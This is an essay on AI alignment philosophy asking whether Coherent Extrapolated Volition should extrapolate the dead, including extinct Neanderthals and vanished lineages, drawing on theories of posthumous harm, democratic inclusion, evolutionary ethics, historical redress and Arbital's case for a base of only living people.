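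Parfit also saw that a person's welfare cannot depend on every wish they have. He imagines feeling sorry for a stranger who seems to be dying and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. This is good for the stranger, but it is hard to believe that it makes Parfit's own life go better. The same case causes trouble for Pitcher's rough definition of harm, which counts anything contrary to a person's important desires or interests as a misfortune for that person. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* quotes this definition and dismisses it as "false and useless". Parfit's remedy was to count only wishes about one's own life. Another is to count only aims, which are wishes the person has done something to fulfil. The Neanderthal's wish for her own group qualifies under either rule, since she spent much of her life working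 for it, but a kind wish for a band she once met would not.

A further worry is that a harm in the distant past may give nobody a reason to do anything now. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He would much rather learn that he had the ten hours, because they are over. If we can disregard past harms in this way, the Neanderthal's misfortune 42,000 years ago might be real but make no practical difference. However, it is easier to discount one's own past pain than someone else's, and the ruin of a life's work may not be like pain at all. Past harms could also still matter to some degree even if they matter less than future ones.

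A more practical difficulty with the worked example is that her wish failed when the last member of the group died, and no superintelligence can reverse that. A claim on the future needs a wish whose outcome is still open. If one of her grandchildren joined a band of *Homo sapiens* and has descendants alive today, then in a sense her family is still going and will end only if humanity does, so she has a stake in our survival. If none did, her wish for her family to continue has failed for good. Breeding new Neanderthals from ancient DNA would do less for her than it might seem, because she wanted particular people and their children to carry on and had no opinion about her genome. So those who lost most completely may have the fewest open wishes about survival, though they could still have open wishes about other things. If she wanted people to leave her child's grave alone, for example,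 an archaeologist could still thwart that wish by digging it up.

Pitcher's reply also covers less than CEV needs. It places the harm at the time when the woman held her wish, but CEV would act on what she would want if she knew more, and she may never have held that wish. Yudkowsky could say that she held it in the sense that Fred wanted box B. This is convincing for box B, because Fred wanted the diamond all along, and fairly convincing for the hunter-gatherer and the paperclips. It is much less convincing for an opinion about how to use distant planets that she would form only after years of education. The further the AI extrapolates, the weaker the case that it serves an interest of the woman who lived.

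### What different theories of well-being imply

Whether her wish gives her an interest depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count, which rules out harm after death, though Fred Feldman's variant lets later events matter a little by giving a pleasure more value if what it is about is true. Desire theorists think people do well when they get what they want, and most versions allow for posthumous harm. But Mark Overvold thought this result so odd that he ruled it out by counting only wishes for events that cannot happen unless the person exists at the time. Objective-list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether they want them or not. Aristotle, for example, thought the fortunes of a man's descendants could be good or bad for him after his death.

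| Theory | What a being needs in order to have interests | Can later events affect the dead? | The Neanderthal's wish for her group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, standard form | Pleasure and pain | No | Its failure cost her nothing, unless she foresaw it and suffered |
| Desire theory, all wishes count | Wishes | Yes | Its failure was bad for her |
| Desire theory, only aims or wishes about one's own life count | Wishes of that kind | Yes | Its failure was bad for her, because she worked for it |
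| Desire theory, the wish must still exist at the time | Wishes | No | It lapsed when she died |
| Overvold's desire theory | Wishes | No | It never counted, because the group could continue without her |
| Objective list | Depends on the list, and possibly no wishes at all | Yes, if the list includes such things as descendants' fortunes | The loss of the group may have been bad for her whether she wished or not |

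A hedonist can agree that a Neanderthal had wishes an AI could extrapolate, but deny that acting on them benefits her. An objective-list theorist may have the opposite problem with a creature that had interests but no wishes to extrapolate. Desire theories fit CEV best because they hold that a creature's interests come from its wishes, which are also what CEV extrapolates.

Heathwood points out that Overvold's case shows people choose between theories of well-being partly by what they already think about posthumous harm, so nobody can settle the matter by first finding the true theory and then applying it to the dead. The dispute is still open. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, argues that we can harm the dead, partly because so much of how people talk depends on it. Fruge goes further than Pitcher and argues that a person can have well-being even after death. Pitcher's version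 seems the most defensible because it doesn't require a victim who still exists after death, but someone who finds the roller coaster case decisive could reasonably reject it.

### From an interest to a say

Even if the Neanderthal has an interest in what happens to her child's grave, the AI could protect the grave without consulting her about anything else. The theories in the table are about what is good for someone, not who should be in charge, so we would need a separate principle to conclude that she should help decide what the AI does.

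The best-known candidate is the all-affected principle, that those affected by a decision should have a say in making it. Democratic theorists use it to decide who belongs in an electorate, a question voting can't settle because someone must first decide who votes. Bengtson (2020) argues in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* that if people can suffer harm or changes in their legal position after death, the principle implies that the dead should have a say too, which its supporters may not welcome.

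Bengtson's doctoral dissertation, *Who Should Decide?* (2020), gives the example of Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after he died. A change to patent law would affect his legal position, so on this principle he has a claim to vote on it. A Neanderthal has no legal position, so she could qualify only through harm or benefit. Bengtson says that most philosophers accept that people can harm the dead. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, say that the dead cannot be harmed.

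Giving the dead political representation is less impractical than it sounds. A person could write in their will how they would vote in coming elections and leave a trustee to cast the votes. Or a third of the legislators could have the right to delay a bill, or demand a referendum on it, if it seriously conflicts with what the dead are known to have wanted. Unlike future people, the dead have at least had a chance to say what they want. But a Neanderthal left no will, so the extrapolation would have to infer her wishes as well as act on them.

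Bengtson rejects the principle after showing where it leads. He and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen considered three reasons people give for it: having a say lets people protect their interests, makes them self-governing and produces the best results. They concluded that none of these explains why any particular affected person must have a vote. For example, when a group starts to decide something collectively, each member gains a tiny share of control over everyone else but loses a large share of control over their own life, so a vote can leave a person less self-governing than before. The self-government reason is even weaker for the dead, because they have no life left to govern.

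Protecting interests is a better reason, but having interests does not seem to be enough. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account...*, point out that animals have interests, yet nobody thinks they should vote as competent adults do. Voters ought to consider the animals' interests for them, and could do the same for the dead. The comparison is imperfect because animals can't weigh up policies, whereas the dead once could, and CEV is supposed to work out what they would conclude. It still shows that a right to decide requires more than having an interest.

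On one view, democracy matters because it is part of living together as equals, so everyone who stands in a social relation to the others should have a vote. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen compare four definitions of a social relation. Two require that people can communicate, and two require that they can treat each other in objectionable ways, such as with racism. Each pair has a version where this is possible in one direction and a version where it is possible in both. The dead qualify under only one definition, which requires only that one party can mistreat the other. In their example, a son publishes his dead father's book as the will asks, but refuses to publish his dead mother's because he thinks women should not write books. He treats her in a sexist way although she can do nothing to him. By the same reasoning, someone who spreads contemptuous falsehoods about Neanderthals because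 they were Neanderthals could stand in a social relation to them.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen count this result against the definition because they take it as a considered judgement that the dead should not vote. Anyone deciding whom to extrapolate can't assume that judgement, because whether it holds is the question they are trying to answer. Under the all-subjected principle, the main rival to the all-affected principle, those who must live under a decision should share in making it. This more clearly excludes the dead, who do not have to live under any decision. But Bengtson finds no better foundation for the all-subjected principle than for the all-affected principle.

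### Burke and Chesterton against Paine and Jefferson

People debated the authority of the dead long before anyone proposed coherent extrapolated volition. Edmund Burke, attacking the French Revolution in 1790, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He denied that one generation had the right to destroy what earlier generations had built and later ones would inherit. In *Orthodoxy* (1908), G. K. Chesterton framed the issue in terms of votes. He called tradition "the democracy of the dead" and argued that the accident of death should no more disqualify people than the accident of birth.

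Neither Burke nor Chesterton was thinking of lineages that died out. Burke was defending institutions that the living had inherited, and a people that vanished handed down none, so his partnership between generations mostly gives a voice to the dead of surviving lineages. Chesterton spoke of "our ancestors", which leaves out everyone whose line ended. But his argument that the accident of death should not take away a person's vote extends further than he took it, because it is hard to see why dying childless should take it away either.

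Burke had relied on a declaration in which the English Parliament, a century earlier, bound the nation and its descendants to the monarchy for ever. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could own the people who came after it, and that each generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it. Thomas Jefferson had written to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it without wasting it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in less than 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. People still make this complaint about the American constitution. Michael Otsuka describes the worry that, because amending it takes far more than half of the votes, the dead can thwart a simple majority of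 the living.

Part of this complaint no longer applies if the AI extrapolates the dead. An eighteenth-century legislator cannot learn that the world has changed, so his rules go on applying to conditions he never imagined, but an extrapolated version of him would know and might drop the rules himself. The other part still applies, because the dead will not have to live with the result. If the dead outvote the living, the living may have to spend their lives under arrangements they hate, while a Neanderthal who is outvoted will not experience the outcome. Someone who thinks that those who bear the consequences should have the say has a good reason to leave the Neanderthal out, even after granting that she has interests.

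But Jefferson's argument also counts against the living base. Suppose the AI extrapolates everyone alive on the day it starts and acts on the result for centuries. Without a great advance in medicine, all those people will be dead within about 120 years, and their descendants will be living under a plan that the dead made for them. Yudkowsky's procedure can replace itself, so the original members might well choose to hand over to later generations, but the choice would be theirs. A defender of the living base therefore cannot dismiss the Neanderthals just by saying that the dead should not govern the living. He could say that only the living can start the AI, but that is a reason for the living to decide whom to include, and it doesn't settle whom they should include.

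## Whether winning or losing changes what a being is owed

A Neanderthal whose line died out and a Neanderthal whose great-grandchildren joined *Homo sapiens* could have had the same abilities and interests, and differed only in that one lost. Someone could think that losing counts against a lineage or in its favor. Winning might be a sign of better values, which would be a reason to listen only to the survivors. Or the losers might deserve a place because the survivors are an unrepresentative sample, because a fair rule would not depend on who happened to survive, because ignoring the dead rewards whoever killed them, or because the winners owe them redress.

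### Survivors as a selected sample

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular environment. Suppose 50 peoples are aggressive and 50 are peaceful, and aggression raises a people's chance of surviving from 20% to 40%. Then 20 aggressive peoples survive and 10 peaceful ones do. An AI that polled the survivors would find a two-thirds majority for aggression, but that majority would not be evidence of whether aggression is good.

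Bad luck works differently, because if aggression made no difference to survival, the survivors would still be half aggressive and half peaceful on average. But if only one people survived, it would have to be one or the other. So if the Neanderthals died out by chance, their disappearance is no evidence against their values, and we would be a very small sample rather than one biased against those values.

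The best-known argument about how selection shaped human values is in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, by the philosopher Street (2006). Street points out that people almost everywhere think they have a reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay a kindness. Other creatures could have valued the reverse, but an animal that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might sometimes feel that they ought to kill another male's young, and our considered morality would probably be different too. Street accepts that culture and reflection also shape what people value. She thinks selection acted mainly on crude inclinations, of a kind that chimpanzees also have, and that these then influenced people's full value judgements.

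She argues against realism about value, roughly the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone would think of them, even after reflection. A realist has to explain how these independent truths relate to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values. If there is no relation, then relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might get there, but only by luck. Careful thought would not help much, because we can test some of our values only against others, which selection also shaped.

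The realist can instead claim that our ancestors survived partly because they could see what was truly good. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which valuing something makes an animal respond usefully to its circumstances, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Parents who feel they must feed their children will have more surviving children, whether or not it is true that they must. The adaptive link account explains the same facts without adding independent moral truths, and Street also thinks it is clearer and better explains why people hold these values and not others.

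A lineage's survival might be weak evidence that its values were good, but only if the tracking account is true. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking are flawed and that realists can therefore resist Street's dilemma. Even if he is right, losing would count against a lineage's values only if those values had caused the loss, and not if the lineage had died out from a shortage of mates.

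CEV does not select people for the quality of their values. One of Yudkowsky's correspondents suggested that a wise minority might have a better vision than everyone else. Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of weighting people by wisdom and kindness, because programmers who chose the criteria would be taking over the world by proxy. He argued that if even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone. So even proof that the survivors were wiser than the Neanderthals would not show that CEV should leave the Neanderthals out.

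Street's argument that natural selection may have distorted our values gives little support for adding the lineages that lost, because selection shaped their values too. Neanderthals' ancestors, like ours, all survived long enough to reproduce, and until about 600,000 years ago they were the same ancestors. Selection would have pushed Neanderthals, like us, to value their own lives and their children's. Counting them could correct only for the effects of evolution since the split, a tiny part of its more than three billion years.

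A deeper problem with calling the survivors a biased sample is that, if Street is right, it assumes the losers should count. Street concludes that no values are true independently of what creatures value. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their values against one another. People can still be mistaken on this view. For example, a man who thinks he may treat outsiders badly is wrong if that belief would not survive the test. But the test has to start from his own values, because there are no independent ones to start from. Yudkowsky describes CEV in the same way, saying that the extrapolation has to climb the mountain "from the foothills of your current self". If there is no independent truth for the survivors to miss, they can only be unrepresentative of some larger group, and choosing everyone who ever had a volition as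 that group already assumes that all of them should count.

A more modest version of the argument does not need that assumption. People who survived because they were aggressive might have blind spots they would want to correct, and the views of a peaceful people who died out could help them do it. But CEV is already based on what the living would want if they knew more, which could include knowing what a vanished people would have said, so the AI could consult the Neanderthals without giving them a vote.

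The argument also applies to fewer lineages than one might expect. It works best where a people's values contributed to their disappearance. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required celibacy and relied on converts and adopted children, and only a handful are left. The argument also works for conquered peoples if greater ruthlessness helped their conquerors win. It hardly applies to the childless Roman, whose neighbours probably shared most of his values and had children. It is also weak for men whose Y-chromosome lines ended, even if clan war was the cause, because many have descendants through their daughters and Street thinks people mostly do not inherit full moral judgements through their genes.

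### The case for the winners

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson takes a less sympathetic view of values that lose. Evolution selects creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans currently do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they barely understand. With enough further evolution, Hanson expects our descendants, biological or artificial, to know that their goal is to have more descendants, because a simple, explicit goal works better than a jumble when circumstances keep changing. A democratic world government that decided who could reproduce would not prevent this, because selection would then favour whoever was best at influencing the government.

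He also warns against thinking you are winning just because something you like is spreading. Suppose someone's efforts make the colour purple more popular. If purple does not help the rest of that person's habits and values to reproduce, those will decline, and purple will eventually decline with them. Generosity can fail in the same way. Someone who builds a useful bridge, and reproduces less in the long run because of it, helps civilisation now but makes bridge-builders rarer in future.

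Hanson is making a prediction, and he allows that people may decide they don't much care about winning. Still, his argument suggests a reason not to include the losers. Other things being equal, a civilisation that spends resources on the wishes of vanished peoples will grow more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so concern for them will become rarer. Anyone who wants that concern to last has to explain what will protect it.

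But Hanson's prediction also applies to the living. Most people today want fewer children than they could have and care about many things other than reproducing, so if he is right, their values will lose too. If losing cancelled a being's claim on the future, the AI should ignore us and serve whoever will eventually outbreed everyone else. Hardly anyone who wants to count only the living would accept that. They want the AI to act on what living people care about even if evolution would have replaced those values, so they can't dismiss the Neanderthals simply for having lost.

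Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop evolution or almost stop it. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until it met expanding aliens. He thinks it would risk gradual decay and would not be worth doing. In a postscript, he adds that some stable situations might let people maximise reproduction and serve other values at the same time. A superintelligence acting on humanity's wishes could be a government of this kind. If Hanson is right that such a government is not worth having, his objection applies to preserving anyone's values, living or dead. If he is wrong, the AI can protect values that would not have survived on their own, and it no longer matters much which ones could have won.

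*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post that proposes an alternative to CEV, defines human values by the moral intuitions that our species evolved, such as a sense of fairness and a horror of incest. Biologists can study what these intuitions are, why people have them and when they misfire. The intuitions firmly rule out an AI that kills everyone, but they do not rank every possible outcome, and they give little or no guidance on questions far removed from our ancestors' lives. Whether a Neanderthal should share control of a superintelligence seems to be such a question.

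If human values are the intuitions that members of our species share, as this definition holds, then living people are a large enough sample, and including the dead would add little. The childless Roman would have the same shared intuitions. A Neanderthal's intuitions may have differed from ours, but they would count as human values under this definition only if Neanderthals count as human.

The post also restricts moral weight to evolved beings. It treats an AI as a tool, like a beaver's dam, and warns that giving AIs rights could cause human extinction. A copy of a human mind running on a computer would still count, because evolution shaped its motives. Neanderthals pass this test as easily as we do, but the reason for the test doesn't apply to them. On this account, moral feelings evolved because they helped creatures with interests of their own to cooperate, and an extinct people can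 no longer cooperate with anyone.

The post offers all this as biology and practical advice, without claiming that anything is right in a deeper sense. It can show that a habit is bad for reproduction, as too much sugar is bad for health. But a person can accept all of the biology and still want to be fair to the Neanderthals.

### Advice from someone who cannot name themselves

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks fairness means Dennis should own the world. To decide whether to listen to Dennis, Yudkowsky would ask people for advice and delete each adviser's own name from their answer. Dennis then cannot recommend himself, and nobody else has any reason to recommend him.

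Yudkowsky also imagines a harder case, in which al-Qaeda has programmers clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry about getting it wrong. They would ignore anyone who told them to give up their religion, so useful advice would have to work for people who were badly mistaken and did not know it. The programmers then consider what they would say to an atheistic American Jew with the same job. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he never would. So they would tell him to extrapolate beyond his present opinions and to include the whole world, since they could not get him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, so he follows it himself.

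Suppose Neanderthals had built the AI 42,000 years ago. We could not usefully have told them to include only *Homo sapiens*. We might have told them to include every living creature that had a volition, and they could have asked the same of us. This is a good argument against limiting the base to one species, but it helps only Neanderthals who are alive when the AI is built, and none are alive now. A rule to include everyone now alive would also leave them out without naming any particular group.

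Whether the living base passes the test depends on whether "now" works like a name. Counting only people alive when the AI starts will seem neutral to advisers who expect to be alive then, even though it favors them. To remove that advantage, suppose that programmers will start the AI in 2526 and want your advice today. You will be dead by then, and your family line may have ended. Many people in that position would ask for some say, and a Neanderthal could ask for it on the same grounds. Others would willingly leave everything to the people of 2526, perhaps because they expect them to be wiser. That answer is respectable, but anyone who gives it should be willing to give it when they are the one left out.

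The test also limits what a Neanderthal could ask for if she wrote the rule. If she gave the past a veto over the future, everyone who lived before her would have a veto over her own people. Yudkowsky's example was that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. People who did not know when they would live might want the past to have some influence, but they would be unwise to give it a veto.

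John Rawls used this kind of ignorance more systematically in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their wealth, their talents, their idea of a good life and which generation they belong to. If they might turn out to be Neanderthals, it seems obvious that they would include Neanderthals in the base.

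The arithmetic makes this less obvious. Suppose 100 people ever live and 10 of them are alive when the AI starts. Behind the veil, each person has a 10% chance of getting a tenth of the say if the base includes only the living, and is certain to get a hundredth if it includes everyone. The expected share is 1% either way. If a share is worth more to people who will have to live with the result, the living base is better on average, because it gives every share to someone who will. Rawls would still have a reason to include everyone, because he thought people behind the veil should make the worst position as good as possible, and a hundredth is better than nothing. But someone who went by the average and thought a say was worth little to the dead would leave the Neanderthal out, even knowing they might be her.

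Rawls did not use the veil in this way. His choosers all live at the same time, though they don't know when that is, and he rejected the idea of an assembly of everyone who will ever live. His main concern was how much each generation should save for the next. At first he dealt with this by assuming that the choosers cared about their own descendants, which does nothing for people whose lines ended.

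The veil of ignorance also can't determine who goes behind it. A chooser worries about being a Neanderthal only if someone has already decided that Neanderthals count. If ants were included, the choosers would write rules to protect ants too. Yudkowsky's test has a similar gap, because someone has to decide whose advice is worth asking for.

A blunter objection is that nobody is actually behind a veil of ignorance. Living people know that they are alive and that they do not belong to al-Qaeda. A programmer may hope that al-Qaeda's programmers would include all of humanity and still trust his own judgement about whom to include, because he thinks he is right and they are wrong. One reply is that he really is ignorant of which of his moral beliefs later generations will condemn, and that al-Qaeda's programmers would also think they were right.

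This seems a good reply to the worry about mistakes, because it gives the programmer a reason to include people who disagree with him and might catch his errors, some of whom may be dead. It does not help much with the worry about luck, because he knows he is not a Neanderthal. If he owes her a place because he might have been born as her, he has to accept that moral principle for its own sake. For anyone who accepts it, the principle covers every candidate with a volition, including the childless Roman, so the losers have the same claim as other dead people and no stronger claim for having lost.

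### Killing people off the list

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure. The living base still gives them one, because a faction can increase its share by killing its rivals before the AI starts. If faction A has 60 members and faction B has 40, A can raise its share from 60% to 75% by killing half of B. A faction could also gain by keeping its own members alive longer or by having more children.

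On a world scale, this incentive is weak if only numbers matter. Killing a million people out of eight billion would increase each survivor's share by about one part in 8,000. Anyone able to kill enough people to make a difference could probably seize the AI instead, and people who commit mass murder usually have other motives. But under Yudkowsky's original rules, a small group with a firm objection can sometimes stop the AI from doing something. People who wanted it done would then gain much more if that group disappeared.

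One proposed remedy is for the AI to count everyone who was alive at a fixed moment. Killing someone after that moment would not remove them from the count, and the AI would not have to recount every time someone died.

If the builders announce the date in advance, a faction that wants to kill its rivals has until then to do it. A date in the past is safer, but a faction may guess that somebody will soon choose one and kill its rivals first. To be sure that nobody killed to change the list, the builders would need a date from before anyone had thought of it, such as 1 January 2004, a few months before Yudkowsky published his proposal. Well over a billion people have died since then, and the AI would have to extrapolate them too. The base would no longer be limited to living people, so its defenders could not object to including the Neanderthals merely because they are dead.

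They would also have to decide how to treat everyone born since 2004. Leaving out all the world's children and most of its students would be hard to defend. Including them restores part of the incentive, because a faction could again gain by having more children, and killing a young woman would keep her future children off the list. If the AI has to reconstruct dead people from the evidence they left, a killer might also gain by destroying records, such as his victim's letters. No choice of date removes the motive to kill for control of the AI itself.

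A fixed date therefore seems worth having, but it does almost nothing for most losing lineages, because incentives affect only people who can still respond to them. Counting a clan that was destroyed 5,000 years ago would not save it, and its killers could not have been deterred by a rule about superintelligence. The incentive argument covers only people who die, and peoples who disappear, between about 2004 and the day the AI starts. Would-be killers would probably find a rule against profiting from elimination just as credible with a clear start date as with no exceptions for older crimes. People who object to a conqueror's descendants inheriting the victims' share are probably thinking about justice more than deterrence.

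### Redress for displacement

Redress requires a wrong, which excludes many candidates. Having no children does not mean the Roman was wronged. If the Neanderthals died out because they had too few births, they were unlucky, and a *Homo sapiens* band that hunted the same animals did not obviously wrong them. A band that killed them for their land might have, but nobody can show that this happened on a large scale. The clearest cases are recorded conquests in which someone took lives or land from people who had a right to them. The farmer whose grandchildren grew up speaking the conqueror's language is a good candidate for redress if the conqueror also took his farm.

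In ordinary politics, the descendants of the victims claim redress from the descendants of the wrongdoers, or from a state that still exists. This becomes impossible for very old conquests. If both sides have living descendants and enough time has passed, everyone alive descends from both, so only the dead themselves have a distinct claim.

The philosopher Michael Ridge argued in "Giving the Dead Their Due" (2003) that the living can owe reparations to dead victims, using slavery as his main case. The living can still act on what the slaves wanted, and many of them wanted their descendants to do well, so helping those descendants can be a way of making reparations to the slaves. This approach suits CEV because a debt to the dead does not need an heir to claim it, so the living could also owe one to a people with no descendants. The AI would have to find something else that those people wanted.

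Even then, people may not owe the victims a vote. If a court finds that a man lost his farm unjustly, it gives him back the farm or its value, not extra influence over everyone else's affairs. The case for a vote is stronger if he lost a vote. If conquerors had not destroyed a village of 200 people in 1500, the villagers might have thousands of descendants today, each with a place in the living base. Giving the villagers themselves a place could return a little of that lost influence.

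Jeremy Waldron gives a reason to distrust this kind of reasoning in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992). What would have happened without the injustice depends on choices that nobody made. The villagers might have sold their land or moved away, and even a good guess about what they would have chosen lacks the authority of a real choice. This is a problem both for the village's claim to a share and for CEV, which acts on predictions of what people would choose. Someone who thinks these predictions have enough authority to guide a superintelligence cannot easily dismiss them when they concern the victims of a conquest.

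Waldron is better known for his thesis that changed circumstances can supersede an injustice. Suppose several groups live on a savannah, each with its own waterhole, and one group starts using another's without permission. While there is plenty of water, this is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one the intruders have been using. They now have a right to share it, because they would die otherwise, so their once unjust use of it has become fair. Waldron claims only that this can happen, not that every old injustice has lapsed this way. An obvious worry is that people who take something unjustly will keep it in the hope that circumstances will change in their favor.

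Something like the drought has happened to land. Billions of people now live where others once lived, and most of them have nowhere else to go. This is a strong reason not to give a continent back to a people who lost it, even if some of them were still alive to receive it. It is a much weaker reason to deny them a say, since including them in the extrapolation base would not leave anyone without a place to live. Including them would reduce everyone else's influence, by an amount that depends on how many victims the AI includes and how much weight it gives them.

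A further difficulty is that living people owe their existence to the displacement. A different history would have brought different couples together, or the same couples at different times, and they would have had different children. A woman whose ancestors lost their land in 1700 cannot easily say that the conquest made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. For the same reason, it is hard to say that the conquest made the conquerors' living descendants better off. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

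This is a serious problem for claims that descendants make on their own behalf, though there is a way around it. The original victims were entitled to compensation. Had they received it, their children, many of whom were already alive, would have been better off. Those children therefore have their own complaint about the failure to pay, and so do their children. A living person's complaint is then about a failure that happened after she was born, so her existence cannot have depended on it.

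The non-identity problem does not affect the dead victims. The farmer was alive before the conqueror took his land, so he would have existed without the conquest. If people can have posthumous interests in the way Pitcher thought, then the farmer has a simpler claim than any of his living descendants, and he would have it even if he had no descendants.

People alive today could owe something for a conquest even if they would not exist without it and cannot honestly wish that it had never happened. Suppose a thief steals two rings, sells one to pay for a sea voyage and meets his future wife on board. Their daughter inherits the other ring. She would not exist without the theft, and she may be glad to exist, but the ring still isn't hers.

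The ring is an easy case because everyone knows who stole it. If the extrapolation base included dead people only to redress wrongs against them, someone would have to decide which conquests in human history were unjust, and many victims had taken their land from somebody else. Programmers who made those decisions would build their own judgments about history into the starting procedure. Yudkowsky refused to include even a short bill of rights in it, because he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. A list of historical wrongs would be much longer, and it would omit the victims of wrongs that nobody recorded.

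## Including them directly or leaving the choice to the living

Programmers who leave all the dead out of the extrapolation base don't have to judge any of history's conquests. If the farmer deserves a place, the living can give him one later, once the AI has worked out what they would think after hearing all the arguments. This is part of Arbital's case for a base of only the living. It assumes that the living would recognise a mistake if they had made one, and that nobody would lose much in the meantime.

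### The case for the living base

Arbital discusses mammals before it discusses the dead, and gives several reasons for leaving mammals out. Programmers might be wrong to think that mammals deserve a say, and if they are right, extrapolated humans will agree and can arrange it. Extrapolated mammals might also want something dreadful, such as a world in which they rule over other animals that suffer. Finally, people disagree about animals, and someone who wants them protected can use some of her own influence to that end. It would be unfair to everyone else if the programmers built her view in so that she didn't have to.

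The article admits that the worries about error and dreadful wishes would also justify programmers in extrapolating only themselves, since including strangers might be a mistake and strangers might want something dreadful too. The reason for including strangers but not mammals therefore has to be political. Unlike mammals, strangers can sponsor the project, let it go ahead, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world.

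Arbital accepts that some dead humans contributed, such as I. J. Good, a British mathematician who predicted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer ones, and who died in 2009. It also thinks that dead humans are less likely to have alien volitions than mammals or intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. Its remaining argument for starting with only the living is political. "The people who are still alive" is a *Schelling point*, an option that people who must agree are likely to settle on because it stands out, and it includes everyone who can take part in the present argument. If a supermajority of the extrapolated living think it would be kind or just to include Leo Szilard, who is dead, the AI can include him then. If they don't, he won't be there to object.

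Both concessions fit Good and Szilard much better than they fit most losing lineages. Good and Szilard died recently and spent years thinking about dangerous technology. A Neanderthal contributed to AI only through her descendants, if at all, and nobody can be nearly as sure what she would want.

The remark about the grave is odd in an article that presents CEV as a way of not being a jerk. A man who breaks a promise to a dying friend also escapes the friend's rebuke, but most people would still call him a jerk. The remark makes more sense as a point about timing. The project has to satisfy people who can withdraw their support before it starts, but it can consider the dead later.

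But some of the people who must be satisfied will die before the AI starts. In Arbital's example, three people agree now on what two others should do with an AI that those two will develop later. If one of the three dies before then, the agreement she helped make will exclude her. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a 30-year wait would exclude nearly two billion people who were alive when the agreement began. Anyone old or ill who understood this would have a reason to hold out for a different rule. Including everyone alive on a fixed past date, which was proposed to remove the motive to kill rivals, would satisfy them too.

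### Infants, uncontacted tribes and the frozen

The standard list includes some people who can't support or oppose anything. Arbital gives four reasons for including them: ignoring powerless living people seems more jerkish than ignoring powerless dead people, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and leaving them out would complicate a simple boundary.

| Who | On the standard list? | Can they support or oppose the project? | Will they live with the result? | Could living relatives object for them? |
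|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncontacted tribes | Yes | No | Yes | None who know about the project |
| Retrievable cryonics patients | Yes | No | If somebody revives them | Often |
| Children born after the AI starts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who died last year | No | No | No | Often |
| The childless Roman | No | No | No | None who know of him |
| A Neanderthal whose line ended | No | No | No | No |

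Infants and uncontacted tribes are easy cases, because they are plainly alive and will have to live with whatever the AI does. Cryonics patients are harder because they are legally dead, so a boundary around "the people who are still alive" includes them only if "alive" is given a special meaning. No one can yet tell which of them are retrievable, either. If simplicity mattered most, they would be the first group to exclude.

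Presence in the future better explains why frozen people would count. Two women die on the same day, and one has her brain frozen. If doctors can one day revive her, she will live under the AI's arrangements, while the other woman and the Roman will not.

Yet presence in the future would also favour children born after the AI starts, who will live with the result for longer than anyone. The living base leaves them out and relies on their parents to care about them. Being alive now doesn't explain Arbital's list either, because it would exclude the frozen. So no single reason produces the list. A defender can fairly say that a rough list supported by several decent reasons is good enough for a first version, but this makes the boundary less clean, and the case against including Szilard depended on a clean boundary.

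### A coalition or a list of who matters

In 2025, LessWrong readers argued about what it means to be included in CEV's extrapolation base. The argument began with the post *Moral Alignment*, which took up Ronen Bar's idea that people should align AI to be good for all sentient beings, and not trust that human values will look after the non-human ones. One reader, Julian Bradshaw, wrote that CEV's one serious problem was that it took only humans as a source of values, which he didn't think was quite just.

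Habryka, who also wrote the post about Vladimir Putin, replied that people who say this are confusing morality with game theory. In his view, each person would prefer the AI to follow only their own values, but they agree to share because they need one another's cooperation to build it. The base is therefore a coalition of those who had to come to terms with one another, and membership doesn't indicate who matters. People who care about animals bring that concern into the base, so animals will get their share if enough people want them to. He added that the coalition might also have to include powerful AI systems if people were cooperating with them.

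On the coalition view, the Neanderthal isn't in the base because nobody needs her cooperation. That would be true even if she mattered more than all of us, so the view doesn't depend on her mattering less than a living person.

Bradshaw accepted the game theory but thought it left the moral question open. He wanted to include human-like beings, and suggested a rough test of asking whether they would fit into the Federation in *Star Trek*. Neanderthals would presumably pass. He also worried that it might be too late to ask the question once the AI was running, because outsiders could then become a source of values only if extrapolated humanity chose to let them. Habryka replied that he saw no need to rush, and that the question was important and difficult, which was why he wanted a superintelligence running CEV to work on it.

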